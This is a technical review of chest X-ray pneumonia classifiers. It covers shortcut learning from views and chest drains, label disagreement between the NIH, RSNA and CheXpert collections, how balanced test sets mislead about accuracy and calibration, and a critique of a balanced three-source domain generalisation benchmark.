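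Both failures can occur with chest X-rays. The view or a chest drain can act like the green cross. The whiteness of a lung can act like the mixed colour, because it depends on both the disease and how the hospital processed the image.

### Links inside one hospital: views and departments

Equal prevalence across hospitals does not remove differences within a hospital. Among CheXpert's frontal images, Janizek and colleagues counted positive pneumonia labels in 2.1% of AP images and 3.9% of PA images. One would expect the reverse, since doctors use AP views for sicker patients. The network they trained to identify the view ranked the test images without error.

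They measured the effect by drawing four sets of 20,000 CheXpert images, each half AP and half PA with 5% pneumonia overall, then training a network on each set and testing it on MIMIC-CXR. The AUC was 0.651 when the two views had equal pneumonia rates, 0.624 when one rate was twice the other, 0.585 at ten times and 0.575 at a hundred times. More than a third of the total loss of 0.076 had appeared by the twofold difference, which is roughly the difference in CheXpert itself. Each set has only one result, so the size of each step is uncertain, but the AUC fell as the difference grew, as it would if the network used the view as a shortcut.

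A small second network that received only the first network's pneumonia score could also identify the view when the rates differed. Its AUC was 0.756 at the twofold difference and 0.496, no better than guessing, when the rates were equal.

To remove this link from the full collection, Janizek and colleagues had to delete 77,117 AP images, 35% of the training set, so that the rates matched. The AUC then fell from 0.791 to 0.684 on CheXpert and from 0.703 to 0.689 on MIMIC-CXR, which nearly closed the gap between the two hospitals.

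Some links between an X-ray's source and pneumonia are easy to detect but help little in predicting the disease. Zech and colleagues trained a network that told Mount Sinai's inpatient and emergency X-rays apart without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. But 93% of those images came from inpatients, so the department alone would predict pneumonia with an AUC of only about 0.51.

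### Chest drains

The best-studied shortcut inside hospitals is the chest drain, a tube that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). Most of the NIH images labelled as pneumothorax show one. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) points out that these patients have had treatment, so a missed diagnosis would do them less harm. Its network had an AUC of 0.94 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found a smaller gap, 0.85 against 0.77.

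A gap like this could arise without a shortcut, for example if larger collapses are both easier to see and more likely to need a drain. Two further results make a shortcut more likely. According to *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), networks gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains even when the patient did not have a collapsed lung. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, deliberately linked drains to collapsed lungs, using only CheXpert images. In their training set, 75% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 75% of the others did not.

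An ordinary network trained on this set had an AUC of 0.995 when every collapsed lung in the test had a drain and no healthy one did. With the pattern reversed, the AUC was 0.226, so the network usually ranked a patient with only a drain above a patient with only a collapsed lung. The two tests used only 100 images in total, and the figures are averages over ten runs. All the images came from one hospital, so balancing between hospitals could not have prevented this failure.

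Newer models that learn from X-rays and reports together have the same weakness. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them on NIH images, and five did better on pneumothorax in patients with drains. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, had done no better than guessing on pneumothorax in another collection, so its result is not evidence of robustness.

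One of the five was MedCLIP, which Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*. They kept its image network fixed and trained 17 simple classifiers, attached at different depths, to detect pneumothorax in NIH images. The final classifier's AUC was 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without, a much smaller gap than in the older studies. Its probabilities were overconfident in both groups.

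There are several reasons not to read the small gap as good news:

- Pedersen and colleagues' counts divide the healthy patients by drain as well as the sick ones. If they calculated each AUC within its group, every image being compared had the same drain status, and the drain could not help to rank them.
- People had marked the drains in the positive images, but a network had marked them in the negative ones. Of five images that Pedersen and colleagues inspected, three had a drain that the network had missed. Such errors mix the two groups and can hide a difference between them.
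- MedCLIP's original training data included the RSNA collection, so its image network may already have seen some of the NIH test images.

They also found that confidence in the positive and negative images diverged only in the last layers. Earlier work with artificial shortcuts had found that small, localised clues take effect in those layers. This is consistent with the model relying on chest drains, but the edge of a collapsed lung is also a localised clue.

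Chest drains can affect pneumonia detection as well. Even in the 50-50 mixture, one of the patches that Gautam and colleagues' network stored for "not pneumonia" matched drains, probably because the negatives included patients with a collapsed lung. A drain therefore suggested that an image was negative, and the network could treat the absence of one as a sign of pneumonia. This would not lower its score on the neutral test, where the negatives came from the same kinds of patients, so such clues may have raised the 63.89%.

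### Equal labels without equal disease

Balancing equalises the counts of recorded labels, including wrong ones. Bernhardt and colleagues matched NIH images to RSNA labels and found that the RSNA readers had labelled 45% of the NIH's pneumonia images positive, and 22% of the rest. A set of 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives drawn from these images by NIH label would therefore be about 34% positive by the RSNA standard. If a researcher combined it with an RSNA set that was half positive, the two sets would have the same recorded prevalence but clearly different prevalence by either group's definition of pneumonia.

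Even when NIH and CheXpert have identical recorded pneumonia rates, knowing which hospital an image came from helps a network predict its label, because the labelling rules differ. If researchers count CheXpert's uncertain labels as positive, for example, a faint opacity from Stanford is more likely to be labelled positive than one from the NIH, where the software discarded such doubtful cases. Joint balancing makes the label independent of the source across the whole set, but not among images that look alike, so a network can still reduce its errors by recognising the hospital and applying that hospital's labelling rule.

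## What a score on a balanced test set measures

Researchers often balance the test set as well as the training set. When half of the test images are positive, a classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% accuracy, so readers can easily see how much better than guessing another classifier is. But accuracy on a balanced test set is a poor estimate of how often the classifier would be right in a hospital, where far fewer than half of X-rays show pneumonia.

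### Accuracy and predictive value

Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by prevalence:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

Accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the proportions of positive and negative images. On a balanced test set the weights are equal, so accuracy is the plain mean of the two, known as balanced accuracy. A classifier that always predicts "no pneumonia" scores 50% on such a set, but 98.8% at the NIH collection's prevalence of 1.2%.

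The table applies the formula to the sensitivity (0.951) and specificity (0.247) that Zech and colleagues measured at one operating point for their NIH-trained network on NIH images. Only the share of positive images changes from row to row.

| Positive images | Accuracy | Accuracy of always predicting "no" | Alarms that are right | Negative results that are right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
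| 50% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 83.4% | 0.70 |
| 22.5% (RSNA) | 40.5% | 77.5% | 26.8% | 94.6% | 0.42 |
| 4% (the outpatients in the earlier example) | 27.5% | 96.0% | 5.0% | 99.2% | 0.09 |
| 1.2% (NIH) | 25.5% | 98.8% | 1.5% | 99.8% | 0.03 |

On a balanced test set, 56% of this network's alarms are correct. At the NIH's prevalence, only 1.5% are, or one correct alarm for every 65 false ones. An alarm multiplies the odds of pneumonia by the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, which here is 0.951 / 0.753, or 1.26. This raises the odds from 1:1 to 1.26:1 on the balanced set, and from 1:82 to 1.26:82 at the NIH's prevalence.

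The positive predictive value, the share of a network's alarms that are correct, depends on the hospital as much as on the network. The network ranked images less well at Mount Sinai than at the NIH, yet 40.1% of its alarms at Mount Sinai were correct because over a third of the test images there were positive.

Balanced accuracy alone is not enough to calculate the other rows. If the two figures were swapped, giving a sensitivity of 0.247 and a specificity of 0.951, the network would still score 59.9% on a balanced set. At 1.2% prevalence, its accuracy would be 94.3% and 5.8% of its alarms would be correct, but it would miss three-quarters of the pneumonias. If a paper reports sensitivity and specificity separately, a hospital can put its own prevalence into the formula.

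Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured how much scores from a balanced test set change when the class ratio changes, using 30 public medical-image tasks, including some with X-rays. They tested each network on a balanced set, then on sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Accuracy differed from the balanced score by up to 0.18, and F1 by up to 0.46. Balanced accuracy and AUC did not depend on the class ratio. Thresholds tuned on the balanced set were no longer the best when the ratio changed.

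### Which negatives remain

AUC compares random pairs of one positive and one negative image, so its expected value does not depend on how many of each the test set contains. If researchers discard negatives at random, it stays the same because the remaining ones are still representative, but the estimate becomes noisier.

The AUC changes if the choice of negatives depends on what the images look like. When a test set mixes two kinds of negatives, its AUC is the average of the AUCs against each kind, weighted by each kind's share of the negatives. Suppose a classifier has an AUC of 0.95 when the negatives are healthy and 0.75 when they have other diseases, many of which also make the lungs look whiter on an X-ray. These two AUCs are invented, but the shares in the middle rows come from the collections, with NIH images labelled "no finding" counted as healthy.

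| Negatives in the test set | Healthy | Other findings | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only healthy people | 100% | 0% | 0.95 |
| As in the whole NIH collection | 55% | 45% | 0.86 |
| As in the RSNA collection | 30% | 70% | 0.81 |
| Only people with other diseases | 0% | 100% | 0.75 |

Four test sets could each be half positive and still differ in how hard their negatives are for the same classifier. The RSNA negatives are harder to classify than the NIH's because Shih and colleagues favoured images with pneumonia-like labels when choosing the RSNA images. As a result, 41% of the RSNA negatives have the NIH's label for consolidation or infiltration, compared with at most 22% of the negatives in the full NIH collection.

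The images that RSNA readers classified as negative are also a mixed group. Among the images with three readings, 1,455 had a majority for "Normal" and 1,200 for "No Opacity/Not Normal", so about 45% of these negatives looked abnormal in some way. A random draw of 6,012 negatives to match the 6,012 positives preserves this mixture and therefore the expected AUC. Drawing only from "Normal" would raise the AUC without improving the classifier.

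A similar choice arises in CheXpert, between the many negatives whose reports do not mention pneumonia and the few whose reports rule it out. Some undersampling methods are also selective. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* used one-sided selection, which removes images from the larger class according to how close they are to other images, before dividing the data into training and test sets, so the negatives in its test sets are not a random sample of the hospital's negatives.

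### From a balanced score to a probability

A classifier trained on balanced data gives probabilities that are too high for a hospital where pneumonia is rare. Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. For any image,

P(pneumonia | image) / P(no pneumonia | image) = [P(image | pneumonia) / P(image | no pneumonia)] × [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)]

The left side is the odds of pneumonia given the image. In a balanced training set the last factor is 1, so the odds from a well-calibrated classifier equal the first factor on the right, which compares how typical the image is of each class. Random subsampling does not change that factor. To get the odds for a real hospital, it is enough to multiply by the hospital's prevalence odds:

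corrected odds = balanced odds × prevalence / (1 − prevalence)

A predicted probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. At 1.2% prevalence, the prevalence odds are 0.012 / 0.988, or 0.0121. The corrected odds are 9 × 0.0121 = 0.109, which is a probability of 0.10.

| Probability from a classifier trained on balanced data | Corrected, 22.5% prevalence | Corrected, 4% prevalence | Corrected, 1.2% prevalence |
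|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

Correction always turns a balanced score of 0.5 into the prevalence, because the image gives no evidence for one class over the other. If the training set was not half positive, the corrected odds must also be divided by the training set's prevalence odds. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker give this general form in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, along with a method for estimating the new prevalence when it is unknown. The method starts with a guess, corrects every score using it, takes the average of the corrected scores as the new guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing.

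Clinical data from outside radiology offer a way to check the formula. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying by the prevalence odds becomes adding their logarithm, which is −4.41 at 1.2% prevalence. The calibration intercept is the average amount that must be added to a model's log odds to correct them. It is 0 for a model that is right on average and negative for one that overestimates risk. If random balancing changes only the prevalence, the intercept should equal the logarithm of the prevalence odds.

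Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained clinical risk models on ten datasets with 605,842 patients, once on the original data and again after balancing the classes. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, did the same for ovarian cancer. The table compares the intercepts given by the formula with those measured in both studies after randomly discarding patients from the larger class.

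| Outcome | Share with the outcome | Intercept from the formula | Measured intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed diabetes (XGBoost) | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 |
| Death in intensive care within 48 hours | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 |
| Coronary artery disease | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 |
| Self-reported diabetes (neural network) | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.83 |
| Ovarian cancer | 19.2% | −1.44 | −1.50 |
| Survival after sepsis | 92.6% | +2.53 | +2.54 |

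The sepsis model predicts the common outcome, so balancing made its probabilities too low, and the sign is reversed, as the formula requires. The formula agrees less well with the results for weekly episodes of low blood sugar, where it gives −2.24 but the two models had intercepts of −1.02 and −0.89.

By the same formula, a threshold of 0.5 on a classifier trained on balanced data is equivalent to a threshold equal to the prevalence on corrected probabilities. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues note that a threshold expresses how many false alarms a doctor will accept for each true case. At a threshold of 0.1 the number is nine, and at 0.012 it is 82. That may be reasonable for a screening test, but it should be a clinical choice and not a side effect of how many negatives someone discarded. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the general rule that relates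 the share of negatives in training to the equivalent threshold.

### When the correction fails

The correction is exact only when prevalence alone changes. Selecting unusual negatives or using a new scanner also changes the distribution of images given the label, and adjusting the prevalence cannot correct for that.

The correction formula also fails when the label is defined differently in the two collections. Suppose a network trained on a balanced RSNA set gives an NIH image a probability of 0.9. Correcting with the NIH prevalence of 1.2% gives 0.10, but that prevalence is for the NIH's pneumonia label, and the network learned the RSNA's. If the share of RSNA positives within each group of NIH labels holds across the whole NIH collection, about 15% of its images would be positive by the RSNA standard. With that prevalence, the corrected probability is about 0.61. The formula requires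 the prevalence of the label the network learned, which a hospital's records may not contain.

The formula is also correct only if the classifier's probabilities were accurate on balanced data, and those of deep networks often are not. Godau and colleagues therefore fit two numbers for a binary classifier, one that scales the log odds and one that shifts them. They use existing labelled images, weighting each class by its expected prevalence divided by its share of those images. In their tests, this kept the calibration error close to zero and cut the average penalty for wrong decisions by 25%, without needing labels from the new setting. However, they created the new settings by subsampling images from the same datasets, so the assumption that only prevalence changes held by design. Their most unequal sets had a class ratio of 10 to 1, whereas a prevalence of 1.2% gives a ratio of 82 to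 1.

Few researchers make such a correction. Godau and colleagues looked at 53 papers from 2020 to early 2023 that used the same datasets and found one that explicitly mentioned recalibration.

The correction can also fail if researchers balance the classes by adding artificial positives. SMOTE, a popular method, creates them by interpolating between real cases. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) found that the formula corrects for random undersampling but not for SMOTE, because SMOTE changes what the positive class looks like. The undiagnosed diabetes model fits this explanation, since its intercept after SMOTE was −1.81 and the formula's −3.18 would have overcorrected it.

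### Arguments for and against balancing

The usual argument for balancing the training data is that networks otherwise favour the larger class. Liz, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *Deep Learning for Understanding Multilabel Imbalanced Chest X-ray Datasets* and add that the rare class is often the one that matters. Classifiers with a threshold of 0.5 do favour the larger class. When van den Goorbergh and colleagues simulated an outcome with a frequency of 1%, models trained on all the data typically had a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100% at that threshold.

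The models had still learned to rank patients. In the ovarian cancer data, a model trained on all the data had a sensitivity of 31% and a specificity of 96% at a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to the prevalence of 0.192, or balancing the data and keeping the threshold at 0.5, gave a sensitivity between 69% and 75% and a specificity between 74% and 78%. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with every method. Balancing therefore had about the same effect on sensitivity and specificity as lowering the threshold, but it also made the predicted probabilities less accurate. At thresholds of 0.3 or higher, decisions based on the balanced models would have been worse than treating nobody.

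Later studies found much the same with more flexible models. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, simulated 18 kinds of dataset and compared six learning algorithms with and without four ways of balancing. In every case, the models trained without balancing were at least as well calibrated as those trained with it. In the ten clinical datasets, Andersen and colleagues found that balancing changed the AUC by a median of −0.002 to −0.01 and made the probabilities less accurate. According to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a 2024 study of 1,566 prediction models on four health databases also found that random resampling generally did not raise the AUC. The same review found that none of 71 empirical studies of SMOTE reported a calibration measure, so the harm to calibration was easy to overlook.

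In the simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, recalibrating on the original data brought the intercept back to nearly zero, but Carriero and colleagues found that recalibration did not always work. The two results are compatible, because recalibration can easily correct a wrong prevalence but cannot recover the data that undersampling discards. With 2,500 patients and an outcome frequency of 1%, undersampling leaves about 25 patients in each class, and one of the simulated models with 24 predictors could not be fitted.

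Liu tested tree-based models on five public datasets. On the most imbalanced, with 70 negatives for every positive, undersampling raised the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies from 0.008 to 0.395. The wrong prevalence in the balanced training data probably explains more of this increase than the small size of the training sets, which Liu mainly blames. A model that had learned nothing from balanced data would predict 0.5 for everyone, and at that ratio the gap would be 0.49. Recalibration with the formula also supports this explanation, since it cut the error by up to 66% and lowered the AUC by only 0.002.

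Nearly all this evidence comes from tables of clinical measurements, not from images. Image networks learn from small batches, and a random batch of 16 X-rays at 1.2% prevalence contains no pneumonia 82% of the time. Balanced batches could therefore help a network learn from rare positives in a way that has no equivalent in logistic regression. Results from one of the ten clinical datasets also suggest that balancing can sometimes help. In that dataset, which has 3.7 million measurements and concerns low blood sugar in intensive care, undersampling raised the AUC of a random forest from 0.88 to 0.91 but made its probabilities much worse. Andersen and colleagues tested only equal class sizes, and suggest that a milder ratio, such as one to four, might do less harm.

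The best argument for balancing a test set is that radiologists can label only a limited number of images. If they can read only 1,000, a random sample at 1.2% prevalence contains about 12 pneumonias, and a sensitivity of 80% has a standard error of 12 percentage points. A balanced sample contains 500 pneumonias, which reduces the standard error to 1.8 points. But to find those 500 before anyone has read the images, researchers have to rely on an earlier label, as Shih and colleagues did, and this changes which patients are in the test set.

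When the labels already exist, discarding negatives has no such advantage. The NIH test set used by Zech and colleagues has about 265 positives and 21,800 negatives. Balanced accuracy on all of these images is 59.9%, with a standard error of about 0.7 points. Keeping only 265 negatives would give the same figure on average, but with a standard error of about 1.5 points. The full test set therefore gives the same easily read score more precisely, and it also gives the predictive value at the hospital's own prevalence. Researchers who balance their training batches can still test on all the images and correct the probabilities afterwards.

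## The balanced three-source benchmark

*Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2021) introduced a small benchmark built from the NIH, CheXpert and RSNA collections, in which half the images from each source are positive. Domain generalisation means training a classifier on several sources so that it also works on a source it has never seen. Most of the paper is about a new training method, and the chest X-rays are one of the datasets used to test it.

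Each source contributes 800 training images, 200 validation images and 400 test images. A network trains on two of the sources, and its score is its accuracy on the third. Mahajan and colleagues also put a false clue into the training images by moving every negative image downwards, by a different distance in each source. They left the test images where they were. The three experiments therefore look like this:

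| Test source | Training sources | Downward shift of negative training images | Is the test hospital new to the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA | NIH and CheXpert | 45 and 35 pixels | No |
| CheXpert | NIH and RSNA | 45 and 15 pixels | Yes |
| NIH | CheXpert and RSNA | 35 and 15 pixels | No |

Only the CheXpert experiment is an external test, because in the other two the network has already trained on images from the NIH Clinical Center under another source's name. But both training sources in the CheXpert experiment come from that hospital, so the training data contain no variation between hospitals.

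### What each design choice secures and costs

Mahajan and colleagues say they balanced the classes "for ease of interpretation", since a network that ignores the lungs then scores 50%. Because they balanced each source separately, the label is also independent of the source, so recognising the source does not help a network predict pneumonia.

Balancing uses 700 of the NIH collection's 1,431 positive images, or about half, while the same number is about 12% of the positives in RSNA or CheXpert. A network in this benchmark trains on 1,600 images, whereas CheXNet trained on 98,637 for its comparison with radiologists.

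The sources are also the same size, and every training batch contains an equal number of images from each. Otherwise, CheXpert would dominate training because Stanford released more images.

Mahajan and colleagues chose the settings and when to stop training by accuracy on validation images from the two training sources. This is realistic, because a hospital that buys a classifier usually has no labelled images for tuning it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that a domain generalisation method is incomplete without a rule for choosing settings. Yu (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, warns that information about the test source can leak in when researchers tune on it. On a different dataset, of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, Mahajan and colleagues found that tuning on the test source raised the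 average accuracy of their three matching methods by 1.0 to 1.4 points.

Tuning on the training sources causes a problem for the X-rays that it does not cause for the photographs. The validation images come from sources in which the false clue works, so the tuning favors networks that use it. This probably affected the choice of which version of each network to keep. Tuning also set the penalty strength in two of the methods to 50, the highest value tried, so a higher one might have scored differently.

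### Patients, uncertain labels and pretraining

Mahajan and colleagues do not say whether they divided the images by patient. The NIH collection averages 3.6 images per patient, and according to *Structured dataset documentation* (2021), a datasheet for CheXpert, only 35% of the patients in its training set have a single image. A random division by image would therefore put some patients in both the training and test sets. This would inflate the scores of networks trained and tested on the same source, which Mahajan and colleagues use as their reference.

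They also do not say what they did with CheXpert's uncertain labels. With the label counts given earlier, the choice would change the test set as follows:

- If they counted uncertain images as positive, about 151 of the 200 positive test images would be ones where the radiologist was unsure.
- If they counted them as negative, about 17 of the 200 negative test images would be suspected pneumonias.
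- If they left them out, the test set would have neither problem but would be easier than real practice.

The code, which Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2020) released as a toolkit called RobustDG, should answer both questions. Its introductory instructions cover only a dataset of rotated handwritten digits. The required software includes TorchXRayVision, which has a filter that keeps one image per patient. That makes a split by patient possible but does not show that they used the filter. In June 2021 they added scripts for reproducing the X-ray results, which are the first place for anyone reusing the benchmark to check both points.

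Mahajan and colleagues also do not say which images their network, a DenseNet-121 like CheXNet, was pretrained on. Everyday photographs are the usual choice, but if the pretraining used public chest X-rays, the network may have been trained on images from the test hospital before the experiment began.

### The false clue

On an image 224 pixels high, the size CheXNet uses, a shift of 45 pixels is 20% of the height, 35 pixels is 16% and 15 pixels is 7%. In the training sources, images with low lungs are always labeled "no pneumonia" and images with lungs in the normal position are always labeled "pneumonia". Moving an image down may also leave a blank strip at the top, depending on how the software fills the gap, and a network could detect that strip even more easily than the position of the lungs.

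All the test images are in the normal position, so a network that relied only on position would call every one of them positive, giving a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 0% and an accuracy of 50%. Because position gives no information in this test, the worst expected result is the same as guessing. By contrast, Gautam and colleagues reversed a shortcut by swapping which hospital supplied the pneumonia images, and a network that relied on the hospital scored close to 0%.

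The clue is unusually hard to remove because position predicts the label perfectly in both training sources, and only the size of the shift differs. Many domain generalisation methods are designed to find features that predict the label equally well in every training source, on the theory that a false clue will work in one source and fail in another. The training labels therefore provide no way to identify this clue as false. Chest drains are a real-world example of such a clue.

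Real shortcuts are rarely this strong. Patients who are too ill to stand may well sit lower in the frame, but no hospital's images separate the sick from the healthy perfectly by position. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) compared methods on four chest X-ray collections and left two artificial shifts out of its X-ray experiments as "not clinically meaningful for x-ray images". One advantage of an artificial clue is that the researchers know exactly what it is and where it occurs.

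### Why match images across sources

Mahajan and colleagues show with a small numerical example that training networks to represent images from different hospitals similarly within each class, as other researchers had done, can fail. The method they tested starts from this objection.

Suppose each X-ray is a single number, the brightness of the lung, which equals the severity of the disease plus a constant added by the hospital's equipment.

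| | Added by equipment | Severity, pneumonia | Severity, no pneumonia | Brightness, pneumonia | Brightness, no pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Hospital 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Test hospital | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

Within each class, brightness has the same range at both training hospitals, where a threshold of 1.5 separates the classes perfectly. At the test hospital, only a quarter of the pneumonia images are above 1.5, so accuracy is 62.5%, although severity alone would still separate the classes perfectly. The representation looked the same at both training hospitals only because the difference in equipment happened to cancel the difference in patients.

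Mahajan and colleagues therefore argue for matching individuals instead of whole classes. If the same patient had an X-ray at both hospitals, the network should represent the two images identically, and any difference between them must come from the equipment. The public collections contain no such pairs, so they tried three substitutes:

- RandMatch pairs random images from different sources that have the same label, and penalises the network when it represents them differently.
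- MatchDG first trains a network to place images with the same label close together, uses it to find the nearest partner for each image in the other source, and then trains a new network on those pairs.
- MDGHybrid does the same and also pairs each image with a randomly cropped or flipped copy of itself.

MatchDG assumes that two pneumonia images from different sources are more alike in their signs of disease than a pneumonia image and a negative one. That is doubtful for these collections, because the NIH and RSNA labels disagree so often that a pair of "pneumonia" images from the two sources will often include one with a visible lung opacity and one without.

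### The results

The table gives accuracy in percent on the 400 test images, averaged over three runs, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training that minimises the average error on the pooled training images. IRM and CSD are two earlier methods for domain generalisation.

| | NIH | CheXpert | RSNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM trained on the test source itself | 59.9 | 66.5 | 73.8 |
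| ERM | 53.4 (1.36) | 60.9 (0.51) | 55.1 (2.93) |
| IRM | 54.6 (0.88) | 63.3 (0.25) | 57.0 (0.75) |
| CSD | 54.7 (0.13) | 64.4 (0.88) | 58.6 (1.63) |
| RandMatch | 53.1 (0.13) | 55.3 (2.25) | 56.3 (3.38) |
| MatchDG | 53.2 (0.65) | 59.0 (0.25) | 58.2 (1.25) |
| MDGHybrid | 57.6 (0.13) | 60.6 (0.25) | 64.3 (0.75) |

Ordinary training scored 18.7 points lower on RSNA, 5.6 lower on CheXpert and 6.5 lower on the NIH than the reference, which was trained on the test source itself. It kept 21% of the reference's margin above guessing on RSNA, 66% on CheXpert and 34% on the NIH. The change of hospital alone cannot explain these losses, because the smallest was on CheXpert, which came from the only hospital the network had not seen. The largest loss was on RSNA, in the experiment with the largest shifts. That fits a network relying on the false clue, although RSNA also had the highest reference score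 and so the most to lose.

The RSNA experiment gives more direct evidence for the clue. Ordinary training reached 79.8% and 81.8% on its two training sources, while networks trained and tested on those sources separately, presumably without the clue, reached only 59.9% on the NIH and 66.5% on CheXpert. Twice as much training data is unlikely to explain the whole difference, so the clue probably does. Mahajan and colleagues do not specify which images produced the two higher scores. If they were the training images, memorisation could account for part of the difference.

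A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much the network used position. Suppose it decides a share *s* of images by position and the rest by the lungs, and is right about a proportion *a* of the latter. On the training sources position is always right, and on the test source it is right half of the time:

training-source accuracy = s + a(1 − s)

test-source accuracy = s/2 + a(1 − s)

The difference between the two accuracies is s/2. With an average of 80.8% on the training sources and 55.1% on RSNA, s is 0.51 and a is 0.60. The network would then have decided about half of the images by position and been right about 60% of the others. This assumes that the lungs are equally informative in all three sources, which is unlikely because the labels differ.

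MDGHybrid was the best method on RSNA and the NIH, and a likely reason is that it was penalized for representing an image and its cropped copy differently. Random cropping moves the lungs within the frame, so this penalty teaches the network to ignore position, which happened to suit the inserted clue. All the methods, including ERM, trained on randomly cropped images, but only MDGHybrid had the penalty. Cropping would not obviously help against a hospital's lead markers or contrast processing.

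On CheXpert, RandMatch scored 5.6 points below ordinary training, and neither of the other matching methods beat it. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that the mixed results come from variability in the images of the training sources. Conflicting labels are another possible explanation, because the training sources were the NIH and RSNA collections, whose readers labelled similar images differently.

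### What 400 test images can show

An accuracy of 55% on 400 images has a standard error of 2.5 points, so its 95% confidence interval extends about 5 points in either direction. For ordinary training, the interval is 50.2% to 60.0% on RSNA, 56.1% to 65.7% on CheXpert, and 48.5% to 58.3% on the NIH images. The NIH interval includes 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

The standard deviations in the results table are much smaller than this because they measure only the variation between training runs. Each run changes the order of the batches and other random choices, but the splits are fixed, so the network sees the same 800 training images per source and the same 400 test images. A standard deviation of 0.13 points, or about half an image out of 400, means that the runs agreed. It does not show how the network would do on another 400 images from the same hospital.

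The 5-point margin is the widest possible for a single run, and the real one may be narrower. If the test set has exactly 200 images of each class, the margin depends on how a network's mistakes divide between the classes. A network that guesses but calls 90% of the images positive has a margin of only about 3 points around 50%, and by that standard 53.4% would be better than guessing. Mahajan and colleagues report only accuracy. Sensitivity and specificity would show which margin applies and how often the networks called unshifted images positive, as the false clue would lead them to do.

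Comparisons between methods are more reliable than this suggests, because all the methods are tested on the same images and tend to misclassify the same ones. MDGHybrid's advantage over ordinary training on RSNA is 9.2 points, or 37 images. Even if the two networks' errors were unrelated, the margin of error for the difference would be about 6.8 points, so the advantage is probably real. On the NIH images, the advantage is 4.2 points, or 17 images, and chance can't be ruled out without knowing how often the two networks disagreed. The same is true of CSD's 3.5-point advantage on CheXpert.

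Choosing the best of several methods adds another source of error. If six equally good methods had independent errors, each with a standard error of 2.5 points, the best would score about 3 points above their average by chance. Methods tested on the same images have correlated errors, so the actual gap is smaller, but it grows with each new method tried on the same test set.

Larger test sets are possible for the more common findings. *Multi-Domain Balanced Sampling Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) describes experiments with 13,760 test images from each collection, which would reduce the margin of error on an accuracy of 60% from about 5 points to 0.8. For pneumonia, the number of NIH positives limits the size of the test set. A balanced test set with all 1,431 of them would have a margin of about 1.8 points but leave none for training.

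### Patients in both the NIH and RSNA sets

Shih and colleagues relabelled X-rays from 12,274 of the 30,805 patients in the NIH collection (40%). A network can therefore be trained on a patient's X-ray from one source and tested on the same X-ray, or another X-ray of the same patient, from a different source.

Patient overlap between the training and test sets probably has a small effect in this benchmark, because the sets contain so few images. The 800 training images from one source come from at most 800 patients, or 2.6% of the NIH's. If every patient were equally likely to appear, about 10 of the 400 test images would show a patient who is also in the training set. The true number is probably higher, since patients with many X-rays are more likely to be in both sets.

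The number of identical X-rays is easier to estimate. If Mahajan and colleagues drew their images at random, the counts from Bernhardt and colleagues' comparison of the labels imply that about six X-rays would be in both the training set of one source and the test set of the other. About two of these would have opposite labels, so memorising those two would lower the score. Six images are 1.5% of the test set, too few to change the ranking on RSNA but enough to affect the smaller differences between methods.

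The same overlap would be a much more serious problem in a larger benchmark. A network trained on the whole NIH collection would have seen every image in an RSNA test set. Researchers can avoid this by removing every RSNA patient from the NIH images before dividing them, using Shih and colleagues' list of matching identifiers.

### Fourteen points apart at one hospital

Networks trained and tested on a single source scored 73.8% on RSNA and 59.9% on the NIH. Both networks had the same design and 800 training images. The RSNA images are copies of NIH files from the same hospital, so scanners and image processing cannot explain much of the 14-point gap. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the margin of error for the difference is about 6.5 points. The remaining explanations are the labels and the selection of images.

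Labels probably account for much of this gap, because the RSNA labels depend only on the image, which is also the network's only input. A reader who applied the RSNA standard perfectly would score 100% on a balanced RSNA test but only about 65% on a balanced NIH test, since about 45% of the NIH's pneumonia images and 15% of its other images would be positive by that standard.

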